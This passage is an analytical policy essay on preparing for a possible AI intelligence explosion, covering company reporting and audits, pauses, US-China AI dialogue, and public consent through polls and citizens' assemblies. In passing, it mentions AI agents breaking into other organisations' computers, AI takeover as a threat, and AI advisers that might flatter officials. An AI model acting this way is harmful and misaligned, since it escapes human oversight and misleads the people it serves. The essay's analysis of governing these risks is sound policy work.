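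Internal systems also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company may not have had to tell anyone, because each change was too small to count under its own criteria. Regulators in California and New York then receive a quarterly summary with the company's description of the risk but not the underlying data, and they have no independent way to check it.

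A larger gap is that the laws that do cover internal use don't specify which indicators of automated research a company must report, as Chan and colleagues point out in their paper on an intelligence explosion. A company could comply without revealing that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic did disclose that it believed it had met the threshold, but in a document for prospective investors.

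### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require standard reports on automated research and that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. An inspector who works on site every day can see changes that would not appear in a quarterly summary.

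METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of outside access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after seeing private data, said Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe roughly what was missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the main findings.

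Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a regulator. Chan and Padarath's team suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry totals, which would let officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

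METR was also there by invitation. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. An auditor who depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody applies pressure. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, as would requiring the auditor to report serious concerns to a public authority.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

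Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most prominent call to slow down in 2026 in an essay published on 12 September. He was responding to the Hugging Face break-in in July and other hacking incidents involving AI agents that became public that summer. He urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

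Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the middle of the year. Anthropic still kept developing new models, and The Indian Express reports that it completed training runs in July, in August and September, and in September and October. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI slowed down or when it returned to full speed.

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its policy in February, so no standing promise required it to stop when it met its threshold in November. The accord that AI companies reached with the White House is also voluntary, in keeping with the Trump administration's preference for letting companies police themselves. A voluntary promise can still be useful, because employees and journalists can hold a company to it. But a company is most likely to abandon the promise when it would lose a lot by keeping it, and it would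 lose the most by pausing during a rapid acceleration.

Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change which company leads. It says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This condition is understandable, but if every company sets the same one and nobody can verify what the others are doing, none of them will have to stop.

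### Verifying an agreed limit

Anthropic says a pause would be credible only if several well-funded companies in more than one country all stopped under the same conditions. They would need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need ways to check compliance, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Countries have agreed to weapons inspections before, but Anthropic points out that the methods and trust this required took decades to build.

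The software loop makes inspection harder still, because it doesn't need more chips. Inspectors would have to know what the existing chips are doing, and a chip running an automated researcher may look much like one answering customers' questions. They might have to examine records of how each company divides its compute, and companies would be reluctant to show those records to foreign inspectors.

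Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to pause particular research tasks in a data centre, so that a company could stop automated research while still serving customers. They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. That would require a measure that still works for the most advanced models, and companies would have a reason to do badly on the test. Funding verification research now would be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't want a pause, because it could not develop these methods in the few months an intelligence explosion might allow.

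### Competition, abuse of power and lost benefits

The usual objection to any limit is that less careful competitors will catch up. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if this happened. The objection is strongest for limits between countries, where no common authority can enforce them. It is weaker within one country, since a law can bind every company there, though foreign rivals would remain. It is weaker still against reporting and outside audits, which take some staff time but don't require a company to give up its lead.

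Powers to stop research could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. Publishing the criteria in advance, applying them to all companies above the same level of capability, and allowing appeals to a court would each make this harder. But these protections only work if a judge can examine the evidence. If the evidence is secret, as much of it was in METR's assessment, the company and the public would struggle to tell a justified order from a political one.

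A slowdown would also delay benefits, including medical treatments. Much of the harm would fall on people who are ill now, so supporters of a pause can't dismiss it as lost company profits. How much is lost depends on what stops. A limit on automated AI research would leave existing models in use, and Anthropic expects these to change the world considerably even if capabilities stopped improving. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software, which people then had to fix. A more capable model would add little there until the repairs caught up. The case for more capable models is stronger where they could find a treatment that existing models can't, because people would then die during a long pause who might have been saved.

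## Preparations that cannot wait

If more capable AI models could find treatments that existing ones can't, they might also be better than people at drafting treaties, designing institutions and planning for emergencies. So anyone who wants to prepare for an intelligence explosion has to explain why people shouldn't leave the hard problems to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to do this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025).

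The case for delaying other preparations is that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. If the first superintelligent system has goals that conflict with human interests, it will take control, and no other preparation will matter. If its goals are aligned with human interests, people can ask it to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra money spent on searching for drugs by hand helps only in the years before that happens. But they describe several conditions under which waiting would be a mistake. The main ones can serve as a test for any measure:

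- Will the problem arrive before AI can help to solve it?
- Will the opportunity to act close before then?
- Does the work take years, even with AI's help?

If the answer to any of these is yes, waiting is risky.

An opportunity to make an agreement can close when people learn who is going to win. Suppose the United States and China each want to build superintelligence first. Most people would prefer a guaranteed fifth of an enormous fortune to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so both countries could gain by agreeing in advance to share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

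### Three cases

The table applies the test to three problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss.

| | Someone uses AI to seize power | Countries or companies claim resources in space | Machines build things atom by atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive before the help? | Yes. Moderately capable AI might be enough, and the group in power would then control the stronger systems | Probably not | Probably not |
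| Does the opportunity close? | Yes. People agree on limits more easily before they know who would gain from breaking them | Yes. Countries may settle new space rules around 2027, and the last major agreement has lasted nearly 60 years | Not obviously |
| Does the work take years? | Yes. Laws and military procedures change slowly | Yes. Treaties take years to negotiate | Not much of it |
| Can it wait? | No | No | Mostly |

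MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts on atom-by-atom manufacturing, in case it affects other problems. Their view that most of the work can wait is right only if they have correctly guessed the order in which technologies will arrive.

The test helps decide when to start, but it doesn't show that a measure would work or be worth taking. It is also less useful to someone who thinks an AI takeover is 90 per cent likely, because on that view the other preparations matter in only one future in ten.

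### A century of progress in a decade

The test matters most if technology is about to change very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress could fit into ten years even without a software loop. Their reasoning is mostly arithmetic about research effort, meaning the total thinking that people and AI systems put into research.

According to estimates from early 2025, the computing power for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while better software made the models about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, these trends would allow AI work to grow 25-fold each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI work was therefore growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, at 2,400 per cent a year, although it started from a very low level.

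They expect AI's contribution to research to match the human contribution within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. The table shows how much they think AI research effort could grow in the decade after that. Only the aggressive case includes a software loop.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 1,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
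| Inference compute | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort (the product) | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The paper estimates that research effort must grow at least 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. Growth in its conservative case is more than 16,000 times that. A later passage gives the conservative growth as ten billion-fold, which contradicts the table, but the argument still holds with the table's smaller figure.

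Jones's law gives a rough check on the figure of 600. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year for a century, the total work done is about 1,250 times what researchers do this year. To fit that much work into ten years, effort would have to rise to roughly 850 times its starting level. This assumes λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

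The conservative case isn't very conservative, however. In it, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient while training compute stays the same. If Gundlach's team is right that most past gains depended on growing scale, algorithms might improve much less. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, the extra inference compute would still raise research effort 1,000-fold. That would be enough if λ is 1, but not if it is 0.5.

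Research also needs laboratories, equipment and human trials, which can't speed up as much as thinking can. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising their requirement to 10,000-fold. They also expect AI systems to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and they say mathematics and computer science could advance far enough to make up for slow progress in medicine. That might produce a century of progress on average, but advances in mathematics would not create the same dangers as advances in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread slowly, would add that a discovery changes little until people use it.

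MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade to show what such a pace might feel like. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The faster pace would matter because people wouldn't also think and talk ten times as fast. It would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

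### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect how good life is, now and in the future. They list ten kinds:

- **AI takeover.** AI systems with goals of their own take control from people.
- **Destructive technologies.** Examples include engineered diseases, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny armed drones.
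- **Concentrated power.** A leader with a loyal automated army no longer needs the support of soldiers and officials.
- **Locked-in values.** A regime uses AI that never changes its loyalties to keep its ideology in place indefinitely.
- **AI agents and digital minds.** Societies have to decide who is liable for what AI agents do, and whether some AI systems deserve legal rights.
- **Space.** Whoever first exploits resources beyond Earth might gain a lead that nobody can close.
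- **New competitive pressures.** The countries or companies that take the most risks grow fastest, and the others copy them.
- **Damage to public reasoning.** AI makes persuasion cheap, while people who fear manipulation stop listening to good arguments.
- **Abundance.** The gains in wealth could be huge, but a small group might keep most of them.
- **Unknown unknowns.** Nobody in 1925 could have listed most of the problems of the following century.

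The evidence for these problems varies widely. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, whereas settling other star systems is still speculation. Listing the problems together is still useful because solving one can make another worse. For instance, merging all advanced AI development into a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give the people in charge extraordinary power. Legal rights for AI systems might prevent cruelty and give the systems less reason to rebel, but those rights could also make a gradual takeover easier.

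### Why defence may lag behind attack

Vaccines illustrate the lag that Chan and colleagues describe, because AI can speed up their design much more than their manufacture and delivery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new biological threat appears every ten years, and that a vaccine takes 10 months to design and another 12 to make and deliver. People are then unprotected for 22 months out of every 120. If AI makes the design of both threats and vaccines ten times as fast, a new threat appears every 12 months, and each vaccine takes 1 month to design and 12 to make and deliver. Vaccines arrive sooner than before, but the next threat appears before the current vaccine has reached everyone.

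The gap should be smaller where both attack and defence are digital. AI can find weaknesses in software and write the repairs. But Chan and colleagues note that organisations can still slow defenders, for example when staff must test a repair before installing it. In some fields, better technology may favour the defender, which would make the world safer.

The order in which abilities arrive matters too, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus might appear before developers know how to stop people misusing it. Defences that don't depend on knowing the exact threat are therefore especially valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, building systems that detect new diseases early, and fitting indoor spaces with far-ultraviolet lamps, which can kill airborne germs. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund better medical countermeasures, and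 cite a biological defence strategy that the research organisation RAND published in August 2026. Carrying out such a strategy would take years because it involves factories, supplies and buildings, so it clearly passes the test.

### Emergency plans and AI in government

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI systems. A useful plan would state who can give orders to an AI company, what evidence they need to do so and how essential services would keep running. War games can reveal which of these details are missing.

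Officials also need to know when to use the plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might never agree that something serious is happening if each advance looks modest on its own. They propose choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. The trigger would have to be measurable, and the existing indicators are poor.

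By late 2026, California required companies to report serious AI incidents, and New York was about to. These reports can alert officials, but the laws don't specify how officials should respond. In September, Chan and colleagues still listed emergency plans among the things policymakers should consider, and judged that the world was not sufficiently prepared.

Governments may also need to use AI to keep up with AI progress. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. A regulator with weaker tools than the companies it oversees is at a disadvantage. Governments could arrange secure access and train staff before an emergency, because officials are unlikely to learn to use an unfamiliar system well during one.

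Access to AI advisers helps only if their advice is good. An AI adviser might flatter a minister or help her pursue her own interests at the public's expense. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, including OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share similar information about the systems they use, so that the public can see which instructions an official AI adviser has received. Publishing the instructions would not prove that the system follows them, so someone would also have to test it.

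### Checks on power

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign, leak documents or work slowly. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed every order, a small group could seize or keep power with much less support. Courts and parliaments would still exist, but they might struggle to enforce their decisions.

As safeguards, Chan and colleagues propose that governments require their AI systems to follow the law, buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, and ensure that citizens have AI that can detect and contest unlawful acts. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that democratic countries should spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no single country or company controls everything.

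These measures are harder to design than they sound. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses? A system that refuses too rarely offers no protection, while one that refuses too often in effect gives its developers a veto over an elected government. Existing constitutions check human officials but don't contain detailed answers to questions like this. A government would need such answers before it could rely on the proposal that AI agents should follow the law, which Chan and colleagues take from a 2025 law review article.

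### Preventing war between states

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may feel pressure to attack first. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an effective missile defence, which would let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. To reduce such dangers, Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents and early warning signs, negotiate limits on destabilising AI, and state whether and how they would try to deter a rival from rapidly automating its research. Making such threats clear can prevent misunderstandings but can also make a crisis worse.

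After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took some first steps by announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange was due by the end of November.

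On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

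The channel also depends on each country's own rules, because a government can't warn its rival about an incident that its companies haven't disclosed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. One likely example is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country.

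Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the more general Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Even Bessent's version depends heavily on what counts as "major" and "involvement", since a person with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not be making much of a decision.

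Relations between the armed forces have improved as well. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It also mentions that China suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Either country could similarly stop answering the AI channel during a crisis, when they would need it most.

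These steps are worthwhile, because even a basic channel takes time to set up and could prevent a rogue AI agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. But as publicly described, the channel covers incidents, not the speed of automated research, so a company could double its pace of progress without causing anything either government would have to report. Competition also continues, and on 16 November, between Bessent's speech and the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

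### Plans built on a wrong model

A plan can do harm if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest slowing an intelligence explosion by speeding up algorithmic progress now, which would leave fewer improvements for AI to find later. The explosion might then start earlier but be less abrupt. This only helps if the limit on software improvement is near enough to matter. If the limit is very far away, the plan would bring the danger forward and leave less time to prepare. They also suggest easing the race by having the United States and its allies build a lead large enough that they can slow down without losing it, but this could provoke rivals to race harder.

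Emergency powers carry a different risk. If a law let a president take over data centres during an intelligence explosion, a president could use it by falsely claiming that one was happening. The power might also remain if no explosion ever came. Legislators can give emergency powers an expiry date, along with the published criteria and court appeals that would help with any power to stop research. These safeguards don't remove the danger completely, so emergency powers need a much stronger justification than preparations such as stockpiling masks.

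MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which you can't buy once the house is on fire. The comparison is fair for measures that need few resources, but nobody knows the odds of an intelligence explosion the way insurers know the odds of a house fire. Measures that would help in many different futures are therefore better than an elaborate plan for one. Better detection of new diseases, for example, would save lives even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

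### Whether institutions learn only from events

Another objection is that governments rarely prepare for something that has never happened. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. The American and Chinese governments announced their AI channel about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On this view, plans written beforehand will go unused until a disaster forces people to act.

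There is much truth in this, but it is also a reason to have proposals ready. After a shock, politicians want to act quickly and tend to choose from those already available. Small incidents and exercises can also teach some of the lessons of a disaster with much less harm.

Learning from events also takes time. Suppose a parliament needs three years to investigate a failure and pass a law. If technology were advancing ten times as fast as it does now, it would change as much in those three years as it would in 30 at today's pace, and the law might no longer fit the problem. Some failures, such as a successful seizure of power, might leave nobody free to correct them.

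### Measures both camps accept

Governments can start preparing before the argument about an intelligence explosion is settled. Some of the main people on opposite sides of it already agree on what to do first. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two sides share. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

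Their long-term views remain far apart. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. But both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do. They also accept that things would not be normal if such AI were in use within a decade, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen.

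Asterisk Magazine, which published the joint text, gives the measures that both sides support:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, which nobody has solved, and developers should also build controls that work even if a system is misaligned.
- Nobody should give current AI systems independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
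- Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Governments should help useful AI to spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company is keeping secret.

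The two camps support some of these preparations for different reasons. *AI 2027* argues that controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls. Both camps would fund research on alignment and control.

The list leaves out the most disputed measures, such as an international pause or an agreement to share power after superintelligence. It also doesn't settle how to apply the measures it contains. Using an AI adviser to summarise evidence for a minister is consistent with the rule against handing over government decisions, but it is less clear whether the rule is still being followed if the minister approves everything the adviser recommends. As their systems take over more of the research, AI companies face the same problem.

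Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, because nobody outside the company could oversee it or coordinate a response. They also admit that if a company does achieve self-improvement, they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general. A government that shares their doubts therefore still has a reason to find out what is happening inside the companies.

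## Public dialogue before a transition

Officials who know what is happening inside AI companies still have to decide how much risk to accept and on whose behalf. There are four reasons to involve the public in that decision before AI progress speeds up much further.

One argument for public dialogue is that the people who would bear the risks should have a say in whether anyone takes them. Someone who loses her job to an AI system, or catches an engineered disease, may never have bought an AI product or agreed to the risk. She doesn't need to know more than the engineers to deserve a say, just as a patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon understands better.

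The choices also depend on values. Suppose every expert agreed that slowing AI research for two years would reduce the chance of losing control of AI from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, and would delay a new cancer treatment by a year. Whether to slow down would still depend on how much weight to give people who are ill now, people not yet born and a small chance of disaster, and AI researchers have no special authority on any of these.

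Policies also need public support to last. A limit on automated research would have to survive elections, lobbying and reports that a rival is catching up. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that governments and companies lost public trust over social media by letting it spread rapidly and not responding until there was a backlash. He wants them to involve the public in shaping AI instead. This is plausible, though he doesn't test it, and governments sometimes abandon even popular policies.

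Finally, deliberation is slow. A citizens' assembly on AI in Switzerland first met on 1 November 2025, and its report came out in February 2026. If AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is now, roughly three months would bring more than two years of progress at the current pace. Participants could be discussing systems that companies had already replaced.

Someone who rejects one of these reasons can still accept the others. But only one of them, that deliberation is slow, explains why the dialogue should happen before an acceleration rather than during it.

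### Cascio's "open singularity"

In *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) called for public involvement. He objected both to enthusiasts who called the Singularity inevitable and to opponents who wanted to suppress the technologies behind it. He thought both groups treated people as bystanders. He expected bans to drive research into secretive agencies and corporations, where the public would have even less influence.

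He returned to the subject in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, according to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In the text of the talk on IEET's site, he said it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring about such a change without including everyone with a stake in it. Calling a singularity "positive" would mean little, he said, if only the few hundred people in the room decided what "positive" meant. He wanted wider participation as early as possible because he thought nobody could balance the world's interests by adding democracy at the end. He admitted that he didn't know how to organise this participation.

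Cascio wanted at least a wider conversation, but he preferred to publish the software too, so that millions of people could look for flaws. Publishing the software is much riskier today, because the methods of automated research could help other companies accelerate and a powerful model could help attackers. The public can discuss what limits to set on AI research without seeing the code.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

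The best-known recent demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, launched in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reported on its unusual mix of signatories in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. The signatories also include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures.

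The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the announcement defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the prohibition would stay in force until scientists widely agree that developers will develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

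One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the text would keep the prohibition in place until both scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public accepted it. Even if scientists agreed, people might object to losing their work or to the power superintelligence would give its owners.

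The statement doesn't explain how anyone would recognise "strong public buy-in". The table gives some possible tests.

| Possible test | What a positive result would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated opinion polls | Most people approve when asked | The result depends on the wording, and many people may have thought little about it |
| A referendum | Most voters in a country accept a particular proposal | One yes-or-no question has to cover many issues |
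| A vote in parliament | Elected representatives take responsibility for the decision | They may never have discussed the subject with voters |
| A citizens' assembly | A cross-section of people approve after studying the evidence | A few dozen people can't consent for everyone else |

These tests would work better together. An assembly could set out the conditions under which superintelligence would be acceptable, and parliament could then vote on them. If polls showed that most people still objected, politicians would have good reason to reconsider.

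None of the tests settles whose consent counts. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so relying on strong support in the United States would leave most of the people affected without a say. But requiring every country to agree would give each government a veto.

A company might also ask for public consent too late. The statement is about superintelligence, but a company could automate its research step by step without ever announcing a decision to build superintelligence. By the time it asked for consent, its AI systems might already be improving too quickly for a proper debate. To be useful, a consent requirement would have to apply earlier, for instance before a company lets AI systems run most of its research with little supervision.

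In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would select three constitutions for AI models, like Anthropic's for Claude, from proposals by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but the federal government would then not buy their models.

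This is one of the few proposals that give ordinary people real influence over AI models. However, it works through government purchasing, so it would have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally for research. It also addresses how models behave, not how fast companies improve them.

### What Americans told pollsters

The table compares five American polls from 2025 and 2026. The figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

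| Poll and source | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 (The Daily Beast) | American public | Getting AI right even if progress is slower, or moving fast despite mistakes | 77 per cent for getting it right, 23 per cent for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64 per cent said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5 per cent said as quickly as possible |
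| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 per cent for care, 20 per cent for speed |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 (CBS News) | 2,051 adults | The pace of AI, and competition with China | Most want AI to slow down, very few want it to stop, and most want the US to develop it faster than China |
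| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64 per cent too fast, 27 per cent about right, 8 per cent too slow |

In all five polls, far more people wanted caution than speed. This is fairly strong evidence, because the polls had different sponsors and asked different questions. But the size of the majority depends on the wording. In the Axios Harris and Fox polls, which gave people two choices, nearly 80 per cent preferred caution. The AP-NORC poll offered a middle answer, and 27 per cent chose it. The Axios Harris wording also makes speed sound unattractive by linking it to a company making mistakes.

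The wording matters even more when a question mentions China. Fox asked respondents to choose between managing risks and staying ahead, and most chose managing risks. Most respondents to the CBS poll, which didn't force that choice, wanted both a slower pace and a lead over China. An opponent of regulation could quote the support for a lead, and a supporter could quote the support for a slower pace, but neither shows which one people would give up if they couldn't have both.

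Support for a pause is similarly hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, yet CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible, because people can want to pause the most advanced systems and still want AI to help their doctors. The polls were also taken nearly a year apart.

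The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this subject, so it has an interest in the poll's results. Its pollsters briefly described terms such as "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking their views. Some explanation was necessary, but the descriptions could have influenced the answers. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible". About 30 per cent of respondents chose neither that answer nor one of the two that made up the 64 per cent, and some of them may have been unsure.

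People agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox's respondents split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress, and only 11 per cent chose the president. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either main party would handle AI better. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. But none of the reported results concerns whether AI systems should be allowed to do AI research, so the polls don't show what people think about self-accelerating progress.

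### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a randomly selected group several days to hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations, whereas most people who answer a poll have a few seconds to think about each question. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of these processes worldwide. It says growing evidence suggests that they reduce polarisation and build trust, but also calls them slow, expensive and difficult to expand.

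The Swiss assembly is a good example because its organisers published a lot of detail. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they sent a survey to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland and asked whether they would take part in a four-day assembly. The table shows how the group changed at each stage.

| Stage | People | University-educated | On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0 to 10) |
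|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Willing and able to attend | 177 | 49 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Attended | 40 | 38 per cent | 8 per cent |

About one in 40 of the people invited answered and volunteered, and the volunteers were more educated and slightly less right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers partly corrected this with a weighted lottery that gave people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. A lottery can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. If people who find AI boring or intimidating tend to throw the invitation letter away, the assembly will still have too few of them.

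The participants met over two weekends:

1. On the first day, they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from a professor at the centre and questioned two members of parliament.
2. On the second day, they heard more expert evidence and sorted their concerns into eight groups.
3. On the third day, they reduced these to five main issues and set objectives for each.
4. On the fourth day, they drafted proposals, debated them and voted where they disagreed.

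The assembly made 20 proposals by the organisers' count, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI providers, a label for work made by humans and a levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses. The participants also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, and worried that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

Nobody has a duty to answer the participants' proposals. The report calls them a "working basis" for further discussion and doesn't mention any commitment by the Swiss government to respond. Without a reply, participants can't tell whether officials rejected their ideas for good reasons or never read them. An organiser could avoid this by getting a named minister to promise, before the first session, to accept or reject each proposal in writing within a few months.

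Belgium held a similar panel over three weekends between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers chose 60 people after sending out 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024). In *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024, participants warn that a few companies have too much power to decide how AI develops. They also say that citizens' knowledge lags far behind the spread of AI, and they ask politicians to follow up on the panel's work.

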